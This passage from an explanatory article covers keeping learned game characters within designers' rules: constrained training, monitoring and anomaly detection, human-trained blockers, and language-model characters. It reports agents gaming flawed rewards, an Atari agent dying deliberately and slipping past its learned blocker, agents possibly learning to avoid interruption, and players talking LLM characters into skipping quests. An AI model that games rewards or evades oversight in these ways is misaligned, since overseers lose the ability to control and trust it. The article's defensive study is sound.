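The success constraint corrects this by adding a rule that the character must reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. While the character falls short, the multiplier for success rises like any other. This constraint alone was enough for the character to learn the task, but unlike the main reward, it gives no credit for getting closer to the goal. The best version, called a bootstrap constraint, therefore uses the success constraint's multiplier as the weight of the main reward whenever that multiplier is larger than the main reward's own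 weight. If success also has a score of 3 in the example above, the weight of the main reward rises about twentyfold, from 0.008 to 0.165.

The policy in these experiments also received the time remaining in the current episode and its own violation rates so far. With this information, a character could learn to take more risks when it has allowance left. A studio that ships such a character has to supply the same inputs in the released game, where an episode may have no clear beginning or end.

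### A larger world

Roy and colleagues also tested the method in a setting closer to a commercial game, a much larger map with mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings and 50 pads that throw a character into the air. They dropped the speed rule and tightened the lava limit to 0.1% of steps. The character learned to reach its goals and obey all four rules, but needed up to 50 million training steps.

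The success constraint was looser here, at 80% of episodes instead of 99%, and the paper does not give the number of random seeds. The method also needed some tuning. Roy and colleagues say on Ubisoft's website that they used the same multiplier settings as in the arena, but the paper lists a step size of 0.00005 for the large map and 0.03 for the arena. The software also updated the multipliers at every step on the large map, instead of every 2,000 steps as in the arena. Developers who adopt the method should expect to adjust these settings, but one set covers all the rules, however many the designers write.

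In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) recommends constrained training as the default because it saves designers several rounds of changing the reward and retraining, though he accepts that it takes longer and that some behaviour does not fit a yes-or-no test. The arena figures support his recommendation, since the failed search over three penalties used about a billion training steps, while a successful run with five rules used 10 million. This comparison excludes any work spent developing the method, but a studio using it for a second character would not have to repeat most of that work.

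### A car that drove away

Ubisoft intern Max Brodeur later applied the framework to cars, which had to follow randomly generated paths at a given speed across canyons, hills and other terrain. Brodeur writes in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars* that one reward function he had seen at the company was almost 400 lines long. He replaced this kind of function with a simple reward and a few yes-or-no tests, each with its own limit.

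The speed rule was awkward to write. A car almost never drives at exactly the target speed, so a test for any other speed would record a violation at almost every step, and its multiplier would keep growing. Brodeur therefore used two tests, one for driving too fast and one for driving too slowly. Because the car is always doing one or the other, the two limits must add up to at least 100%. With limits of 55% each, the car has to divide its time fairly evenly between the two. These limits don't restrict how far the car's speed may be from the target, so a car that alternated between very slow and very fast driving could meet both.

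After a few hours of training, the cars turned round at the start and drove away from their destination at the right speed until the episode ended. The path rule measured only how far a car was to the left or right of the path, so a car driving the wrong way along it broke no rule. Brodeur added a test for whether the car was progressing along the path. After about 20 hours of training, the cars drove the right way, and those that started facing the wrong way had learned to turn round.

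He reports this result in videos and gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the cars were. The loophole still shows a limitation of constrained training. The training worked as intended and found penalties that met every limit, but it could not reveal that a rule was missing. The character had as much incentive to exploit the gap as it would with hand-set penalties.

### Limiting the loss of skill instead

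Designers sometimes don't know how often to allow a behaviour. Learned characters in 3D games often shake from side to side or spin on the spot, which looks odd to players, but they need to turn sometimes to find things. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) instead set a minimum for the character's score and reduce shaking and spinning as far as possible while keeping the score above it. They suggest setting the minimum at 80% of the best score a character reaches without any penalty.

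To measure shaking, they count how often the character switches between left and right in its last eight moves and divide by seven, the largest possible number of switches. A complete turn counts as one spin. The penalty weight depends on the average return over the last ten episodes:

weight = W·sigmoid((average return − minimum) / h)

Sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, W is the largest weight allowed and h sets how gradually the weight increases. If the minimum is 80, W is 1 and h is 5, a character averaging 60 points early in training has a weight of only 0.02, so shaking is barely penalised. At 80 points the weight is 0.5, and at 90 it is 0.88. The character therefore learns to play first and to move naturally afterwards, which avoids the paralysis that five simultaneous rules caused in the arena.

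Ho and colleagues tested this in *Banana Collector*, a small game in which a character gathers yellow bananas and avoids blue ones. They trained each kind of character three times for a million steps. A constant penalty weight of 1 gave the lowest score. It almost eliminated shaking, but by the end of training the character was spinning about as much as one with no penalty. Characters with an adaptive weight shook and spun far less than the unpenalised character and scored only slightly lower. The researchers also recorded 80 games played by eight people. One adaptive version, which used a slightly different formula for its weight, shook about as much as the human players and, like them, hardly ever spun.

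They then trained characters on four games from DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D research environments. In two of them, the adaptive weight almost eliminated shaking and spinning with little or no loss of score. In a laser-tag game, even the character trained without a penalty stopped most of its shaking as it improved, so the penalty made less difference.

The method failed in the fourth game, where the character has to find a hidden platform and remember its location. Searching requires a lot of turning. Whenever the character began to do well, the penalty weight rose and discouraged the turning that had made it successful. Its score then dropped, and it kept fluctuating. The character still did better than one with a constant penalty but worse than one with no penalty.

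This approach suits behaviour that is merely unattractive. It protects the character's score but sets no maximum on shaking. It also needs a hand-written test for each odd habit. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares such tests with software that looks for loops in behaviour. The software might catch repetitive habits that designers had not thought of.

### Longer tests in Doom

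More recent experiments compare several ways of adjusting the penalty. For *HASARD* (2025), Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy built six tasks in the engine of the shooter *Doom*, with policies that see only the screen. In one task, the character must fire rockets at moving enemies without hurting neutral characters nearby. In another, it jumps between platforms above lava. They trained each method for 500 million steps with five random seeds.

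A fixed penalty balanced reward against violations but did not guarantee that violations would stay within the limit. The standard multiplier kept violations close to the limit, but it often earned the lowest rewards, and its constant adjustment made the character drift above and below the limit. Another method replaced the simple update with a PID controller, which engineers also use to hold a temperature or speed steady. The standard update reacts only to accumulated violations. A PID controller also responds to how far the character is over the limit now and how quickly that is changing, so it can ease off before it overshoots. This method consistently met the limits and most often earned the highest reward among the methods tested.

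Tomilin and colleagues also mapped where a character went during 100 million steps of training to collect health items and avoid poison. It began by bumping into walls, then ran everywhere and picked up a lot of poison. Next, it reduced its violations by hardly moving, and only later learned to collect many items safely. A developer who stopped training during the cautious phase might wrongly conclude that the limit was too strict.

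Starting with easier versions of a task can reduce this caution. The researchers trained one character for 100 million steps on each of three difficulty levels, and another for 300 million steps on the hardest level alone. On the hardest level of the poison task, the first character earned a reward of 18.82 and the second earned 6.65. In the rocket task, the rewards were 15.32 and 11.46.

Results are much worse in some shorter experiments. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that standard multipliers worked poorly with small limits. Even with the limit relaxed to 0.5, the method failed to converge within a million steps in simple environments, probably because the multiplier adjusted too slowly. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a variant for about a million steps on a simulated task called FormulaOne-L2. The variant exceeded all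 three limits tried, and with a limit of 15, its final cost was 33.8. There were only five training runs across the three limits, so this is weak evidence about the method in general.

The *Doom* characters trained for 500 times as long, which may explain much of the difference, though the tasks and software also differed. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that, in theory, the standard method is guaranteed to find the best policy within the limits only if it has infinite data. A studio has to stop training at some point, so it should measure the character's violation rate instead of assuming that training has met the limit.

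### What a limit still allows

A character can meet its limit and still behave badly. At ten decisions a second, a 1% limit allows 360 violating steps in an hour of play. The limit applies only to the average, so all 360 may come in one stretch of 36 seconds. Designers can reduce violations by setting a stricter limit, but when Tomilin and colleagues did this in the *Doom* tasks, the characters earned less reward.

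The character will also break the limit while it is learning, because the multiplier rises only after violations occur. This hardly matters when the studio trains the character on its own machines, but it would if the character kept learning in matches against players.

A limit also applies only to the character's average behaviour across the conditions in which it trained. Suppose the designers limit time in lava to 1%, and only one of the ten training maps contains lava. If the character spends equal time on each map, it can stand in lava for 10% of its time on that map and still meet the limit. Players who choose that map would then see ten times as many violations as the designers intended. The designers could set a separate limit for each kind of map, though each extra limit makes training harder.

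Human players can change the conditions too, for example by luring the guard to the edge of its district more often than any training opponent did. The multiplier cannot adjust to this, because it exists only during training. If the guard starts spending 5% of steps outside its district after an update, the designers will find out only if someone is still measuring the rate.

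## Monitoring behaviour and reviewing anomalies

A studio that records the town guard's play can use software to search the recordings for anomalies, meaning behaviour that differs from a reference set of normal play, whether or not it does any harm. People then have to decide which anomalies matter, which is hard mainly because there are many and few are serious.

### What to record

A reviewer needs enough information about an odd episode to work out what happened. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes a report format that other studios could copy. At Riot Games, Maniar and Banatt built Buddy, a tester that uses a large language model to play a small role-playing game and report problems. Each report contains what Buddy expected, what it observed and whether the problem stopped it from continuing. The game engine adds the position, quest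 state, time and latest screenshot, so the report contains reliable facts even if the model's description is wrong.

For a learned character, the studio should also record the policy's inputs, the probability it gave each action, and the versions of the policy and the game. If a shield replaced an action, the studio should record both the original and the replacement. Otherwise, reviewers could not see that a guard was trying to attack the baker ten times a minute.

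Storing a full record of every episode soon becomes expensive. At 500 bytes per step, a million episodes of 6,000 steps each would take up 3 terabytes. The studio could save a short summary of every episode and keep the full record only for flagged episodes and a random sample of the rest. It needs the random sample to find out what the detectors miss.

A record can also leave out the behaviour that matters. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained attackers to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie of EA's ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Their software recorded how an attacker scored only if it took a shot. One attacker unexpectedly learned to score without shooting, so the software did not record its method.

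### What counts as normal

The reference play can come from people, from a scripted character or from an earlier version of the learned character that testers approved. Human play is a natural choice for a racing opponent, but few people have played as a town guard, so the guard's designers would probably use an approved earlier version.

A character can resemble the reference and still behave incorrectly. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an experiment that measured resemblance and correctness separately. The researchers planted 45 bugs in three small games and used a separate program to check whether testing agents had triggered them. They used 427 recordings of human play only to judge how humanlike the agents' behaviour was.

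The approved recordings used as a reference also have to cover the situations the character will meet. If they contain no thieves, every chase will look abnormal. Software should compare chases with other chases and festivals with other festivals, so the studio needs enough recordings of each.

Averages can make poor references. Fuchs and colleagues summarised each attacker's method by its average shooting position and most common type of shot. One attacker shot from either of two places, depending on where it started, and took about a third of its shots from more than two metres away from its average position. Similarly, a guard that always stands at either the gate or the fountain has an average position between them, where it may never stand. The studio should instead store how often the guard visits each place.

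### Counters and distances

The simplest monitor is a counter for each violation that the designers have defined. It can show that the guard spent 5% of its steps outside the district this week, against a limit of 1%, which reviewers can understand at once. A few well-chosen counters can cover many problems. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes Wuji, a testing tool that used four automatic checks derived from 1,349 real bugs. In tests that included two commercial combat games, it found three new bugs that the developers confirmed. But a counter only detects the violation it was defined for, so one that tracks leaving the district will not show that the guard has started blocking shop doorways.

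To look for behaviour that nobody has listed, software can measure how far the character's choices are from the reference. One such measure is the Hellinger distance, here in a version that runs from 0 for identical choices to 1 for choices with no overlap:

H = ½ · [(√p₁ − √q₁)² + (√p₂ − √q₂)² + …]

Here p₁ is the probability that the character takes the first action, and q₁ is the probability that the reference policy takes it in the same state. Suppose the approved guard patrols with probability 0.7, waits with 0.2 and chases with 0.1, while the new one patrols with 0.1, waits with 0.2 and chases with 0.7. The distance is ½ × (0.27 + 0 + 0.27) = 0.27.

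The software then has to combine the distances from thousands of steps into one score. An average can hide a short lapse. If the distance is 0.9 for six steps and 0.01 for the other 5,994, the average is only 0.011. The range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest, is 0.89. That is large enough to show the lapse, but a single harmless surprise can raise the range just as much.

### Detecting policies that exploit their reward

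In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether distances like these can identify a policy that has started to exploit its reward. They trained policies of different sizes in simulations with flawed rewards. In one traffic simulation, the designers mainly wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small policies let their cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that highway traffic never had to slow down, and the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

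This change was abrupt, with policies behaving acceptably up to a certain size and completely differently beyond it. A studio that gives its character a larger network could therefore get a new kind of behaviour without warning. Agents can also exploit flaws in the game. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, Pan's team rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some found a bug that kept their plane stationary at the start of the level.

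For each detection task, the researchers chose a small or medium-sized policy with acceptable behaviour as the trusted policy. They ran each unknown policy for 5 episodes in the traffic simulations or 32 in a pandemic simulation, and at regular intervals compared its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same state. One researcher had labelled the unknown policies acceptable or problematic, leaving out ambiguous cases.

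Each detector's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the table is another measure of distance between probability distributions.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
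|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The range worked best in the pandemic simulation, where the average Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly worse than guessing. But the averages worked better than the range on three of the traffic tasks. A developer who doesn't yet know what has gone wrong can't tell which detector to trust.

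Even the better scores are modest evidence. The 81.0% score comes from comparing seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, and it means the detector ranked 17 of the 21 pairs correctly. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of problematic policies it flags with the share of its flags that are correct. On that first task, all three detectors scored 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging every policy.

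### Learned detectors

A learned detector derives its model of normal play from data. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses a recording and then reconstructs it. If trained only on normal episodes, it usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error signals an anomaly. An isolation forest repeatedly divides the data at random and flags episodes that end up alone after only a few divisions.

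*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compared several detectors on 2,156 training episodes that three experts had labelled. Recall is the share of bad episodes that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the ratio of written reward to intended objective | 42.3% | 65.1% |
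| Isolation forest | 70.1% | 64.5% |
| Autoencoder | 72.4% | 67.1% |
| Six specialised detectors combined | 78.4% | 81.7% |

The ranking is plausible, but the exact figures may be unreliable because the paper is a preprint and gives two different AUROC scores for the combined detector, 0.808 and 0.863. Some of the six detectors also require a measurement of the designers' real objective, and a studio that could measure that reliably would probably have used it as the reward.

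### Using other agents as testers

Monitoring can begin before release if software plays against the character and provokes unusual behaviour. Fuchs and colleagues first trained 20 attackers separately against the *NHL 26* goalie. All 20 settled on one of two ways to score. The researchers then trained attackers one after another and stopped rewarding any method an earlier attacker had found. A method counted as the same if it used the same type of shot from within two metres of the earlier position.

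Training ten attackers this way took 14 hours on one PC, and training 30 took 48 hours. When the researchers first showed their results to the development team, six of the methods matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiments used an old version of the game in which those exploits still worked. The matches are good evidence that the attackers find exploits people care about, but they don't show how many unknown exploits the attackers would miss.

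Fuchs and colleagues still need people to distinguish exploits from scoring methods the designers intended. They note that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them. Testers can give the software a list of acceptable methods in advance so it doesn't keep reporting them.

Maniar and Banatt measured what Buddy, their language-model tester, misses. They made two versions of each of 48 quest scenarios, one with a planted fault and one without. The faults included unreachable objects, misleading directions and characters of the wrong type. Depending on the language model, Buddy found between 21 and 31 of the 48 faults, and between 0% and 10.7% of its reports were false. With GPT-6 Astra, it also found 11 faults that nobody had planted.

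A second language model judged the reports, with access to the game's code and a list of the planted faults. A studio looking for unknown problems has no such list. The planted faults were also mostly in quests, so the results provide little evidence of how well Buddy would notice a learned guard behaving oddly.

These testers can still help explain odd behaviour. Buddy once got stuck between a cart and a rock, and Maniar and Banatt point out that non-player characters can fail in the same places. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) reports a character that passed through walls and floors because a missing asset left nothing for it to collide with. It would be better to repair the wall than to retrain a character to avoid the gap.

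### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose the monitor flags an episode in which the guard stood in a shop doorway for two minutes. A tester watches the recording and checks whether a fault in the game caused this. If the guard chose to stand there, a designer decides whether that was acceptable. An engineer who works on the policy can then look at what the guard observed and which actions it considered.

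The designer might dismiss the alarm because the guard was keeping a thief inside. The reviewers should record that reason so they can treat similar cases the same way. If the guard was blocking ordinary customers, the team could add a hard rule that makes it step aside after three seconds. This fix is quick, but the guard may then stand just beside the door and still be in the way.

Retraining the guard with a penalty for blocking doorways might work better, but it takes longer and can disturb other behaviour, as EA found when it corrected its football goalkeeper. If the guard traps players or breaks quests, the team should replace it with a scripted guard until a new version is ready. The team can do this quickly only if it has kept the scripted guard working.

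Human testers then have to check the correction by repeating the original exploit to see whether it still works. Fuchs and colleagues warn that running their search again is not enough, because two searches on the same game can find different exploits. Reusing their old attackers does not work either, because a small change in the goalie's behaviour can make them fail without fixing the weakness.

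Automatic replays can do some of this work if they adapt to the current state of the game. Maniar and Banatt used a language model to convert Buddy's successful runs into scripts that run without the model. Some early scripts failed because they relied on the recorded position of a character who had since moved, so the replay software now checks positions before acting.

### Why most alarms are false

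Suppose players complete a million episodes with the guard, and it does something seriously wrong in 100 of them. A detector that flags 95% of the bad episodes and only 1% of the normal ones raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The detector misses the other five bad episodes, so reviewers never see them. Reviewing all 10,094 alarms at 30 seconds each takes about 84 hours.

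The false-alarm rate has far more effect on this workload than the detector's ability to catch bad episodes.

| Normal episodes flagged | Total alarms | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 195 | 49% | 1.6 hours |

The precision reported in a research paper can therefore be very misleading. In the test by Shihab and colleagues, 21.3% of the labelled episodes were bad. Their combined detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 6% of the normal episodes. If it performed the same way on the guard's million episodes, it would raise about 61,000 alarms, and only about one in 750 would be real. Maniar and Banatt warn that their share of false reports is not a false-positive rate. Half of their trials contained a planted fault, far more than a studio would expect in a nearly finished game.

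A second detector can reduce the time spent reviewing alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 586 alarms remain, which take just under five hours to review. But this works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If both react to chases, both will flag the same harmless chase.

Reviewers also don't need to find every bad episode if many have the same cause. Reviewing a random 1,000 of the 10,094 alarms takes about eight hours and should turn up about nine real ones. If most of the 100 bad episodes involve shop doorways, nine examples are enough to reveal the problem. Sampling will probably miss a serious fault that occurs only once or twice in a million episodes, so designers should give any such fault they can anticipate its own counter.

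### Human intervention during training

A person watching a character in real time can block a bad action before it happens. One early method stored each blocked action with the state the character was in, so that software could block the same combination again. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this method and notes that storing combinations is not enough if there are endless ones to block, because the software then has to generalise from examples.

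Later that year, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a classifier to do so. They called it a blocker, because it learned from a person's interventions and then blocked actions in that person's place. They tested it on three Atari games and chose one outcome in each to treat as a catastrophe:

- In *Pong*, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
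- In *Space Invaders*, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In *Road Runner*, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

The agent could avoid each of these catastrophes at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of two researchers acted as overseer and watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer blocked it, a safe action replaced it and the agent received a penalty.

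The researchers then trained the blocker on these decisions. They set its threshold low, so that it would block some harmless actions but rarely miss a dangerous one. The blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the blocker, agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the agent still died, but the rate fell from about once every 200 frames to about once every 10,000.

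### Penalties without a blocker

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that lost reward for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them after the first phase. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than the highest return an agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them entirely.

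To find the reason, the researchers counted how often a *Pong* agent with a blocker still attempted a catastrophic action. During normal training, it did so 0.012 times per episode. When they stopped the policy from learning further, the rate fell to 0.003. When they also made the agent always choose its most probable action, it made no attempts.

The agent seems to have been forgetting what it had learned. Once it avoided the bottom of the screen, it no longer received penalties there, and continued training gradually overwrote the lesson. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A studio that freezes its policy before release prevents further forgetting, but it could freeze a version that has just forgotten something important, so it should test the exact version it plans to ship.

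### How Road Runner got past the blocker

In *Road Runner*, dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level. The agent could earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master, so it had an incentive to die on purpose.

An early blocker prevented the agent from getting itself killed in the usual way. After about 16 million frames, however, the agent found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the blocker failed because this position looked so different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

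The researchers checked the 20,000 frames that had trained the blocker and found mistakes in the labels, which took only 20 minutes to correct. With the corrected labels, the new blocker allowed 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.002 for the old one. However, the agent could still earn reward by dying and repeating the first level, so it still had an incentive to find cases that the blocker got wrong. Changing the reward so that repeating the level earned nothing would have been a useful addition.

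The *Pong* blocker was much more reliable. It stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Its task was much simpler, because it only had to recognise a paddle close to the bottom of the screen.

### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as follows:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

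In *Pong*, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker needed about 120 catastrophic examples. Collecting those examples would take 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds of the overseer's time, or nearly four and a half hours.

This took so little time only because an untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days of continuous work. The researchers estimated that a person would have to watch an agent play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms and ledges, for at least a year, because the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the places where it could fall.

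Studios can reduce the time people spend on monitoring by creating dangerous situations on purpose. The guard's designers could start hundreds of short episodes beside a baker holding a knife, instead of waiting for the guard to meet one on patrol. Because a violation in a test build harms nobody, they can also let it happen and label the recording afterwards, so the overseer doesn't have to react in time to prevent it. Someone still has to think of the dangerous situations in advance.

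### Learned blockers since 2017

Later work has tried to get more from each hour of oversight. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues had an agent first learn to predict the effects of its actions and then plan with those predictions. A person oversaw the agent's first 1,000 steps, and the researchers trained a blocker on that person's decisions.

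In a small grid world where the agent had to avoid water, this blocker missed no dangerous actions on a separate test set, although 19% of the actions it flagged were safe. The agent still entered the water 22 times during training with the blocker, compared with 100 times without it. An ordinary agent without the planning stage entered the water 157 times with its blocker and 188 times without. Prakash and colleagues say that a blocker is especially likely to fail in states the agent has never encountered.

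Most of the recent work concerns robots, which can damage things while they learn. *UniIntervene* (2026) notes that many methods still rely on a human operator to decide when to step in. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control. A human can still take over as a last resort. This precaution is sensible because, as the review *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, a model that intervenes in a person's place must itself be reliable.

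The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that requests human help only when a state is unfamiliar or the robot seems likely to fail. Its developers set the thresholds according to how many interventions people can make. A game studio could set its alarm threshold the same way, based on the hours its reviewers have available. But according to the survey, neither human judgement nor this kind of automatic selection has been shown to detect every unsafe state.

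Intervention can also distort what the character learns. If someone rescues the guard from the drawbridge and the guard then completes its patrol, training may credit the success to the decision to walk onto the bridge. The survey describes a robotics method that avoids this by giving actions before a takeover no credit for success after it. According to the survey, an agent rewarded for finishing a task may also learn to avoid being interrupted, though some learning algorithms do not have this problem.

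### Harmless novelty and harmful routine

An anomaly score measures how unusual behaviour is, which is a poor guide to how bad it is. The guard might take a new route through the market because a player has blocked the old one with crates. If reviewers treat every surprise as a fault, they will gradually train away the variety that made a learned character worth having. They can keep a list of acceptable novelties, as Fuchs and colleagues do for scoring methods, but each entry should be narrow. An entry that excused everything near the market would also hide a guard blocking the market's only exit.

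Harmful behaviour can look normal too, especially if software compares one action at a time. Suppose that at each step, the approved guard has a 1% chance of moving from the street into a shop doorway and a 10% chance of leaving the doorway. In the long run, it spends about 9% of its time in the doorway (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10)). If a new version differs only in having a 1% chance of leaving, it spends half its time there. Yet the squared Hellinger distance between the two versions' action probabilities is zero in the street and only about 0.02 in the doorway.

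*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found the same effect in a simulation of diabetes treatment. One policy's insulin doses were close to the trusted policy's at each step but usually slightly lower, and the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The paper recommends comparing how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there.

They tested this as a way to restrain policies during training. In the diabetes task, a policy that had to choose actions similar to the trusted policy's scored −74,800, no better than the trusted policy's −72,600. A policy that had to visit similar states and take similar actions in them scored −47,600. An unrestricted policy scored −599,000. They compared policies by training a network to tell their play apart, and a studio could use such a network as a detector. For the guard, comparing maps of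 where each version stands would be enough to reveal the problem in the doorway.

A detector is also less reliable if the studio uses its score as a training penalty. Pan and colleagues warn that training would then optimise the policy against the detector, much as it optimised the *Road Runner* agent against its blocker. Keeping one detector out of training gives the studio a more independent check.

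### When normal play changes

Reference play goes out of date. If an update adds a night market, the guard may suddenly trigger thousands of alarms while doing its job properly. Players also change their tactics, so the guard encounters different situations even if its policy stays the same. Shihab and colleagues list this kind of drift among the reasons detection would be harder in a released product than in their experiments.

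Replacing the reference automatically creates a different problem, because gradual changes can go undetected. Suppose the monitor compares each month with the previous one and raises an alarm only if the share of time the guard spends in doorways has grown by more than 10%. If that share grows by exactly 10% every month, it will rise from 9% to 28% in a year without an alarm. The studio can avoid this by keeping the original approved recordings and comparing new play with both those and the current reference. It should add recordings to the reference only after someone has reviewed them, and keep fixed limits on the violations that matter most.

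### Tired and inconsistent reviewers

A person who has dismissed 200 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one too quickly. In robotics, *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a "human bottleneck", in which constant supervision limits training because people get tired, react late and cost a lot. Game reviewers can pause a recording, so their reaction time matters less, but they still lose concentration.

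Reviewers also disagree about what counts as bad behaviour, and their mistakes carry over into any classifier trained on their decisions. The studio can have two people review some of the same recordings and discuss where they disagree. It can also mix in recordings with known faults to see how many the reviewers catch. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) similarly plants exploits in text games to test language models, so that software can check reliably whether a model has used them. Planted faults can reveal when reviewers are getting careless, although real faults may be harder to recognise.

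### When review comes too late

Reviewing an episode after it ends cannot help a player whom the guard trapped during it. Faster review shortens the delay but rarely removes it. If the guard traps one player in every 10,000 episodes and players complete a million episodes a day, it will trap about 200 people in the two days a team takes to respond.

A studio needs a hard rule, or a blocker that acts before the guard does, to prevent harm it cannot accept even once. For lesser harm, software can respond during play without waiting for a person. If a player has had no way out of a room for five seconds, the game can switch the guard to a simple script that walks it to an open space, and save the recording for review. A false alarm then causes only a few seconds of slightly dull behaviour, so the studio can make this detector far more sensitive than one whose every alarm takes up a reviewer's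 time.

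## Characters that run on language models

Suppose the town guard's designers now want to let players talk to it. They could write a few hundred lines of dialogue, or connect the guard to a large language model and let players say whatever they like. The model generates a new reply each time, so the designers no longer know in advance what the guard will say. If its replies can also open gates or start fights, they don't know exactly what it will do either.

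### From conversation to command

The game sends the model text describing the character and the current state of the game, along with the player's latest words. The model returns a reply, which software turns into speech, and sometimes a command for the game engine.

Epic Games, the maker of the shooter *Fortnite*, offers such characters through a tool called conversations, meant for people who build their own small games, known as islands, inside *Fortnite*. According to its *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite models process the player's voice and write the reply, and software from ElevenLabs speaks it. The island's creator writes the character's personality and knowledge and can change both during play, for example to keep the character informed of the player's progress.

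An island's creator does not train Gemini, so they cannot apply a reward penalty when a character swears. Neither can a studio that uses another company's finished model. A studio that trains its own model could penalise bad replies, but it would first need a test to identify them.

The supplier may also replace the model, and instructions that worked well with the old model may work less well with the new one. Kotaku reported that the Darth Vader character Epic added to *Fortnite* in May 2025 used Gemini 2.0 Flash. Less than a year later, Epic was using a newer Gemini model for conversations.

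### Commands the engine will accept

Hard rules still work for commands. In Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, the creator registers each action a character may trigger, along with a description of when to use it, the type of data the model must return and the function the game then runs. According to Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, the data can only be whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, choices from a fixed list and text.

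The guard's designers might register three actions: opening the gate, giving directions and fining the player. The model could still write that the guard is burning down the market, but the game would have no function to carry that out. The list therefore works much like an action mask. Creators can also cancel an action during play, so the designers could remove the gate command whenever the gate must stay shut. The game's code needs to check numbers separately. If the model returns a fine of 5,000 coins, the code can cut it to a maximum of 50.

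A list of permitted commands doesn't prevent the model from using one at the wrong moment. *Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts role-playing game from the Chinese developer Everstone Studio, has many characters that run on a language model. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* reports that players completed quests without doing the work by persuading some of these characters. The guide site AllThings.How describes a hidden check on whether a conversation has met a certain condition. If it has, the character becomes the player's friend and sends gifts. If a check like this is based only on the conversation, a player can pass it by lying convincingly about what they have done.

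The game's code can check the facts instead. In one of Epic's examples, a character asks for a password, and the function behind the action looks up the player's progress before granting access. In another, a player has to reach a certain level and persuade a character to open the city gates. The engine can verify the level, so only the persuasion is open to manipulation. Designers should leave a decision to the model alone only if a wrong decision would be acceptable.

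### How PUBG Ally divides the work

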